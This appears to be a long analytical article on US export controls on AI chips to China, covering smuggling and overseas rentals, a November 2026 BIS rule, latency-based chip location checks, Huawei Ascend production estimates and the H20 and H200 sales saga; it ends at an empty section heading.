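In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and had been sent from Singapore to Malaysia. He said investigators did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

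### The rule of November 2026

Three days after the resignation, BIS announced a rule on rented computing power. The timing suggests a connection, although the problem had been well known for years. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

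Reports give different dates for the rule because BIS announced it on 15 November, filed it for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on a large scale got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule requires a licence to sell or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not ban renting as such. The computing limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, equal to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 each. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would exceed it several times over.

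Sellers and data centre operators therefore have to find out who the final customers are and who owns them. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected data centres, because the rule counts them together. The rule also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with headquarters in the United States do not need this licence, but the seller must report the shipment. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five countries.

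Customers can get around the rule by hiding behind shell companies, as Tan warned before it came out. The rule also doesn't seem to reach chips that never leave the United States, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. Tan had argued for restricting rentals from foreign and American data centres together, because restricting only the foreign ones would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Congress would probably have to pass a law to restrict the American rentals.

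It is also unclear how the rule affects older contracts. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's computing power for five to seven years, so some operators could lose the customers they built for. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments, which could create legal risk for operators who thought they were complying.

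Tan expected China to retaliate against controls on rented computing by restricting exports of other goods, and thought the controls might also make Beijing push harder to develop its own chips. Beijing restricted rare earth exports after the Affiliates Rule of 2025, though it was also reacting to American tariffs. China makes 93 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets, which the US defence industry needs.

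### Checking where the chips are

CNAS argues that the US could enforce its rules much better at little cost. Smugglers probably made more than twice BIS's enforcement budget in profit from just three reported cases. BIS's total budget was $191 million in 2025, and CNAS wants Congress to raise it to $313 million and to reward people who report violations, as the US already does for financial fraud. It also wants chip owners abroad to prove from time to time that their chips are not in China.

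One way to check a chip's location is to time its answers. A trusted computer in Singapore sends a message that only that chip can answer and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The nearest part of China is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a round trip takes about 20 milliseconds, before any other delays. If the answer arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because an ordinary network fault can also cause a delay.

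The check would help officials find missing chips early. If a company has bought 10,000 chips but can get responses from only 6,000, inspectors know to investigate that company. At present they may learn about a diversion only after somebody has sold the chips in China.

Nvidia has objected to anything that would let outsiders control its chips remotely, and in August 2025 it warned that hackers could exploit such features. This objection applies less to location checks, which need not be able to switch off a chip. But customers may not trust that a chip with a location check can't also be controlled remotely. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking features in the H20, and buyers in other countries may also dislike having to tell the US government where their equipment is.

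Location checks also don't prevent renting, since a chip in Malaysia rented to a customer in Beijing would pass every check. To control rentals, the US needs to know who the customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for requiring cloud companies to find out, even if the government then lets the business continue. Tan replies that cloud companies would have to do much of this work. Higher costs could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, though China has few to export for now.

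### How rerouting affects China and Huawei

Smuggling and renting have offset a substantial part of the controls' effect. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Epoch's central estimate for smuggling and King's lower figure for renting add up to about 1.3 million more. If these rough figures are right, Chinese companies got more than half of their computing power by smuggling and renting. But without the controls, they could have bought Nvidia's best chips openly and in much larger numbers.

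Smuggled chips are also expensive. Epoch AI found that dealers might charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One reported order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip, compared with a normal price of about $25,000 implied by other cases. Buyers also get no support from Nvidia when the chips fail. Renting avoids most of these problems, which probably explains why large companies such as Alibaba relied on it to train their best models.

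Rerouting weakens the argument that export controls build up China's chip industry. To supply 660,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei would have had to make more than 800,000 of its 910C processors, each equivalent to roughly 0.8 H100s. That is about as many AI chips as SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei shipped in all of 2025. Chinese developers who used Nvidia's chips also kept writing software for CUDA, so they did little to improve Huawei's software. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models that Chinese organisations developed on their own by 2025, and found that only two used Chinese chips for training.

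Huawei may not have lost many sales, though. It was short of memory chips and already had more customers than it could supply, so most people who bought smuggled chips could not have bought Huawei's instead. The effect on its software is probably larger, because developers choose a platform early and find it hard to switch later.

Better enforcement could therefore eventually help Huawei, a drawback that supporters of the controls tend to overlook. If the November rule works, companies that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia will have a stronger reason to adapt their software to Huawei's. In the short run they will mostly have less computing power, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace what they lose. But if Huawei overcomes its memory shortage, the rule will lead some customers to switch to it who would otherwise have stayed with Nvidia.

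## Huawei since 2019: how much China's own AI chip output has grown

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce. If the export controls have led China to make more of its own AI chips than it otherwise would have, most of the extra chips should be Huawei's.

### From the Entity List to the Mate 60

When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company lost its American suppliers but kept TSMC, because TSMC's chips had too little American content for the rule to cover them. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that any foundry made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei's phone business suffered most. It had briefly been the world's largest phone maker in mid-2020, but it sold its cheaper Honor brand that November, and its consumer revenue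 fell by about half in 2021.

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Critics took it as proof that the controls had failed, since BIS had written the 2022 rules partly to keep Chinese foundries from making such chips. Supporters of the controls pointed out that the processor was made with an older process than the 5-nanometre one TSMC had used for Huawei's Mate 40 in 2020. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said there was no evidence that SMIC could make the chips in large numbers.

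Both sides were partly right. SMIC went on to make the chips in large numbers, but three years later Epoch AI still classes SMIC's best mass-production process as 7-nanometre. The phone was also weak evidence about AI chips, which need much larger dies and a lot of fast memory.

### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Published estimates for 2025 alone differ by a factor of four. The table gives chips per year.

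| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, for all of China | | 200,000 | |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | | 300,000–400,000 | |
| McGuire, median case | | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | about 300,000 |
| Epoch AI | | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The higher figures for 2025 are probably right, although they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its data from SemiAnalysis, where Patel works. McGuire presented 800,000 chips as twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published their figure three months earlier. The assumption McGuire meant to be very generous was therefore close to the best available estimate. McGuire's figure of about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power still holds, because it already assumed 800,000 chips.

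Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 now looks much too low. Huawei designed a chip around a slower kind of memory, although Patel and colleagues had thought only high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was suitable for the leading language models.

Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre business takes in as much in about twelve days as Huawei expects from AI chips in all of 2026.

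The total computing power of the AI chips Huawei makes is growing more slowly than the number of chips, because the average new chip is weaker. If the one-die 910B performs half as well as the two-die 910C, Huawei made about 550,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI expects 880,000 in 2026. That is a rise of about 60 percent, compared with 88 percent for the number of chips.

The critics' case looks stronger when only chips made entirely in China are counted. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 750,000 chips with a slower memory that Chinese factories can supply and 240,000 with Chinese HBM. At half an H100 each, they total roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. If SMIC also makes nearly all their dies, which seems likely now that the TSMC stock is running out, China's fully domestic output will have grown from almost nothing to half a million H100-equivalents in about a year.

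### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

Huawei sells two versions of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. They share the same dies but have different memory.

| Chip | Computing performance (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

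The B300's lead over the 950 widens from 5 times to almost 7 on 4-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use to run models. Huawei is probably further behind in real performance than in these specifications. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, according to McGuire.

Huawei's replacement for its best chip is slower, which is unusual. McGuire takes this as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China and may have got nearly all its earlier dies from TSMC. Epoch AI's explanation is that Huawei chose smaller dies because more of them would work. Both explanations could be true, since Huawei would have had less reason to shrink the dies if TSMC were still making them.

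The 950DT compares better on price. Epoch AI assumes it costs about $20,000, half as much as a B300, which would give the two chips the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), so buyers may now get less for the money.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910Cs, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 910C has about a third of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, so the whole system has nearly 1.8 times the computing power of the rack (384 ÷ 72 × ⅓). Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia*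 (2026).

Huawei's next system joins 8,192 chips, but they cannot all exchange data at full speed. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, while data sent between distant chips passes through several shared links. Epoch AI thinks this design could work well for models with many small experts, like DeepSeek's, if the software keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to check this. Building larger systems also does not increase China's total supply of AI chips, because a chip used in one system is unavailable for others.

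### SMIC's yield and capacity

A single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail much more often than small ones. In a common model:

*yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)*

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those dies work, only 12 percent of dies of 800 square millimetres would work on the same production line. Applying the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips shows why it redesigned them:

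| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die (square millimetres) | 665 | 400 |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
| Finished chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5 | 13 |

On these assumptions, a wafer of the slower chip delivers more than twice as much computing power. The true figures could be higher if Huawei sells partly faulty dies, as Nvidia does.

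Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If 20,000 of those wafers a month went to Huawei's AI chips, they would be enough for 6 million Ascend 950s a year by the table's figures, four times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. This is roughly why Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC was no longer the main bottleneck.

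Yu Chengdong, who has long run Huawei's phone business, said in 2026 that China's advanced factories could not meet the demand for both phone and AI chips, according to Huxiu. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC is running at 98 percent of its capacity, but this is weak evidence about its advanced production lines because SMIC also makes many older chips.

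A higher defect rate could explain much of the disagreement. If only 50 percent of the phone dies worked, the same 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 2.3 million Ascend 950s a year instead of 6 million. Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the real rate, so estimates of how many AI chips SMIC could make are very uncertain.

Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It had bought almost none in 2022.

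### Chinese-made memory

Memory supply limits Huawei's AI chip output more than die supply does. Huawei has nearly used up its stock of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the main Chinese supplier, only began making HBM in quantity in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips.

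Huawei responded by dividing the work of running a model between two kinds of chip. In the first step, called prefill, a model processes the user's whole question at once. Prefill needs a lot of calculation but much less memory bandwidth than writing the answer token by token. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, probably with a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already made in large amounts, and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

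This was a clever but partial way around the shortage, because a data centre full of 950PRs would generate answers slowly, even though it would process questions quickly.

CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory production to convert to HBM. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues add that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List. BIS had not done so as of September 2025.

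Huawei will have to share this memory with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which also design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that their growth will reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028. Cambricon, a start-up whose chips are popular with ByteDance, also competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Having more Chinese designers gives customers more choice, but it adds few chips to the total as long as they all depend on the same foundry and memory maker.

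Prices reflect tight supply. According to Huxiu, the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by October, mostly because HBM had become more expensive. That explanation fits poorly with the idea that the 950PR uses no HBM, though a general memory shortage could have raised the prices of both HBM and the 950PR. The 910C had already sold out by August, as Amanda Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap persists*.

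### Software, and DeepSeek on Ascend

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, has a poor reputation. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek has adapted its next main model, V4, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which marks some progress. The company also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and would equal about 80,000 H100-equivalents. But The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run them.

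At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers can now write much of their code once and run it on either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe the arrangement as a trade: Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to show how well they work, and DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy enough computing power. They call Huawei's software "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

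Epoch AI disagrees and puts CANN years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel's judgment deserves some weight because they tested the 950PR themselves. But DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers for this kind of work, and an ordinary company may not be able to do what they can with an Ascend chip. AsiaOne reports that Huawei counts 5,270 developers using its AI chip software each month, which is very few for a platform meant to replace CUDA.

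Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If those processors were as fast as the 910C, Meituan had about eighteen times the computing power of the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3, so it would have had enough. The hard part is keeping so many chips working together for weeks without a failure. As far as outsiders know, that is where DeepSeek's attempt with R2 went wrong.

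A captive market should help Huawei most with software, because Huawei can fix the faults that users find in CANN without any wafers from SMIC. Epoch AI accepts that the export controls push work onto Ascend and could start a cycle of improvement, but thinks the cycle has barely begun.

### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans is the most detailed public forecast of Chinese AI chip output. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, works out how many chips that memory would support, and converts that number into H100-equivalents.

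For 2026 the sum looks like this:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

These chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces slightly less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6 percent.

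Epoch AI then estimates how much Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT, allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, and assumes that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. It also assumes that Nvidia buys 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in 2027 and 2028. On these assumptions, Huawei's output stays around or below 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia makes nearly 100 million.

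The gap has two parts, and they move in opposite directions:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total advantage | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory makers close much of the first gap, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that the total only halves. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last until 2030. Nvidia will also start stacking processor dies in 2028, while Huawei plans to do this with its Ascend chips in 2030, after practising on phone processors, which are smaller and cooler.

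The study first concluded that Huawei's chips would remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. At an event in September 2026, Huawei brought forward its plans for its next chip, the Ascend 960. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reports that one version will launch in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the other in the third quarter. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary that accounts for the new plans, puts the lag at around four years in both chip performance and total output. An earlier launch helps little if Huawei cannot make many of the chips, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand.

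The 1 percent figure leaves out smuggled memory and, more importantly, chips like the 950PR that need no HBM and make up half of Huawei's output in 2026. If Huawei still made 750,000 of those in 2028, its share would rise to about 1.4 percent. Measuring by memory bandwidth instead of calculation speed gives 3.2 percent. Epoch AI also estimates that the share would reach 11 percent if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion.

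None of these changes would nearly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. The forecast would be further off if China got working EUV machines before 2030, or if Washington relaxed its controls on memory. It also assumes that Nvidia keeps doubling its output every year, and a slump in AI spending would hurt Nvidia first.

McGuire's simpler calculation gives nearly the same result. In the median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and their combined computing power falls from under 3 percent of Nvidia's to 1 percent. Even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

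### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images offer a partial check on these estimates. Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, estimated the site's computing power from the cooling equipment on its roofs. The size and number of the cooling units show how much heat the buildings can shed, and therefore how much electricity the servers inside can use. Blurred, coloured fan blades in some images show which buildings are running.

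Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them were operating by August 2026. Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's sales that those three hold about 105,000 of its 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910Bs. Together, these chips have the computing power of an estimated 81,000 H100s (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000), which is about 7 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

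Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one. The site has room to grow and the region has abundant electricity, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028. China can evidently build data centres faster than Huawei can supply powerful chips for them.

### What the optimists expect

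The Straits Times reports that Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market for AI chips to reach 646 billion yuan by 2030, and that the bank's analyst Charlie Chan sees Huawei's "effective gap" with Nvidia narrowing as Huawei improves its packaging, networks and software.

The forecast barely conflicts with Epoch AI's. At current exchange rates, 646 billion yuan is about $95 billion, only slightly more than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026. Chinese chipmakers could supply that whole market and become very profitable while producing a small fraction of the world's AI computing power. Chan's point about whole systems is harder to judge. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive there, but finds too little evidence from real use to say how far good systems make up for weak chips.

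Optimists also expect Huawei to sell abroad, the last step in the critics' argument. Huawei has looked at markets including Malaysia and Egypt. But Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, said in October 2026 that the company had no plans for a full overseas expansion because it was far from meeting demand at home, according to Huxiu.

### Market share and capability

Xu also said that, by Huawei's own data, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. That would be a fast change. Nvidia still had 55 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, by an analyst's estimate that Kok and colleagues report. Statements like Xu's often appear as evidence that the controls backfired, but, as with Chinese toolmakers, a market share can also rise because foreign competitors sell less. An invented example shows how misleading it can be:

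| | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Imported computing power | 950 | 30 |
| Domestic computing power | 50 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 |
| Domestic share | 5% | 90% |

Domestic output has grown more than fivefold and domestic companies hold nearly the whole market, yet the country's total chip supply has fallen by 70 percent. Domestic output would have to rise from 270 to 970 to restore the original supply.

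Huawei's share also depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each and 20 of Nvidia's B300s at $40,000 each. Huawei's share would be 83 percent by number of chips, 71 percent by spending and 50 percent by computing power. Huawei has not published how it measured its share.

China's actual supply has not collapsed as it does in the example, because Chinese companies also smuggle and rent Nvidia's chips and Huawei's output has been growing from a higher base. But China is clearly still short of chips. DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the newest ones, according to Kok and colleagues, and start-ups such as Moonshot may have to rent computing power from larger rivals.

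### How much of the growth the controls caused

Some of this growth would have happened without the export controls. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, before the United States restricted its purchases, so it already intended to compete in AI chips. The worldwide AI boom then raised demand for every supplier. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 117 percent in the year to July 2026 with almost no revenue from China, while Huawei, in a protected market, expects growth of 60 percent. Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and would probably have done some of that anyway.

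Other parts look like a direct response to the controls. A company that could still order from TSMC would have had little reason to spend $7.3 billion in a year on equipment for its own factories. DeepSeek probably would not have rewritten its tools for a weaker chip if it could have bought as many of Nvidia's as it wanted. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers, according to Huxiu. Nvidia has an interest in making that argument, but the effect on customers is hard to doubt.

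The controls also prevented a lot of growth. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it could buy enough HBM. That would be about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, more than four times Huawei's expected output and about a sixth of Nvidia's. They assumed that SMIC could make all the dies, which Yu's remarks put in doubt. Still, the calculation suggests that a ban on Nvidia's chips alone, with no limits on memory, might have produced much of what the critics predict.

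Nobody can say exactly how much of Huawei's output the controls caused, but even all of it would be small compared with what China could have bought from Nvidia. If Huawei would have made no AI chips in 2026 without the controls, they added 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's production that year. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. At 20 percent of Nvidia's computing output, China would have got 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

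Even without the controls, Beijing might have kept Nvidia out to protect Huawei. China would then have bought far fewer American chips anyway, and the controls would have harmed China less than this comparison suggests. But Huawei would also have had a protected market without Washington's help, along with TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, so less of its growth could be attributed to the controls.

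The comparison could change after 2030. In a deliberately optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that by 2030 China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. In that case, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That begins to approach the share of Nvidia's sales that China once had, although Nvidia will presumably make far more in 2030 than in 2028. The controls are unlikely to give China more computing power this decade than it would have had without them.

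## Selling to China again: the H20 and H200, 2025–2026

If losing Nvidia's chips pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei, being able to buy them again should slow that shift. In July 2025 the United States reopened sales of the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to fit the US limits, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much faster H200. Neither chip reached China in large numbers, mainly because the Chinese government did not want its companies to buy many.

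| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US stops sales of the H20, and Nvidia writes off $4.5 billion |
| July 2025 | The US says it will license the H20 after all |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its American rival AMD agree to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chips in China; Chinese officials warn companies against the H20 |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi Jinping agree on a one-year trade truce in Busan, South Korea |
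| December 2025 | Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the US government |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review H200 applications case by case |
| July 2026 | Chinese officials reportedly tell some companies they may buy limited numbers of H200s |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chips to China |

### The H20 and the 15 percent deal

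The April 2025 ban was expensive for Nvidia because the company had designed the H20 for China, and customers elsewhere could buy faster chips. The Trump administration reversed the ban three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The 15 percent payment was an unusual condition for an export licence. A fee doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army, so the deal made Washington look willing to trade the ban away.

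Chinese companies then bought very few H20s. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the three months to October 2025, out of total revenue of $57 billion, and large orders "never materialized", according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Its write-off in the spring had been 90 times as large. The US government's 15 percent share of the sales would have been $7.5 million.

### The H200 licences

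The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, and can do nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20.

The White House apparently relaxed the controls partly because it feared Huawei and overestimated how many chips the company could make. The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited press reports that White House officials thought Huawei's CloudMatrix system performed as well as Nvidia's best rack, and expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910C chips in 2026. But CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 430,000 910Cs that year.

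Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence for a chip like the H200. It now considers each application, but the seller has to meet several conditions, which come from Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank:

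- The exports must not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including checks on its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Exports to China may not exceed half the volume that the company has shipped for use in the United States.

The US government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

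Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon says all three companies have ties to the Chinese military. IFP had estimated that the rule's volume limit would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s, so BIS had probably approved close to the maximum.

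### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

According to IFP, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. But a Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold any to China, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia had made another 250,000 by early March, when it paused production to wait for import approvals from Beijing. Later that month, it said it had approvals and would resume production.

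By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. The story also cites a July press report that Beijing might let in fewer than 200,000 in total. Companies could use the H200s to train models, but officials wanted them to run models on Chinese chips.

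| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to sell, by May 2026 | more than 3.4 million |
| BIS approved, by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s Beijing might allow, by the July report | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026, estimated from revenue | about 89,000 |

The last figure is a rough calculation. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China that quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and IFP gives a reported price of $27,000 per H200, which works out to about 89,000 chips. Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. It would take about nine such companies to reach that total, so Nvidia may have counted some chips as sold that were still in Hong Kong.

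Most of the 600,000 can't have been part of those sales, because at $27,000 each they would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia may still own them, intermediaries may have bought them earlier, or the sources' number may be too high.

Prices suggest that Chinese companies would have bought many more. By late October, an unofficial dealer was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $880,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s cost $216,000 at the reported official price, although a server contains other expensive parts.

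Beijing did not shut out every Nvidia product. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that needs no special permission from Washington. The orders are worth more than $35 billion at list prices. If Nvidia delivers all the cards, they will bring in far more revenue than the H200 has, but the H20 showed that orders do not always become sales.

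On 17 November, five days after Jensen Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and expected no such sales in the next quarter. She gave no reason. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Beijing's limits may also have left few chips to ship. Over nineteen months, Washington, Beijing and then Nvidia had each stopped or restricted the trade.

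### Congress and the White House

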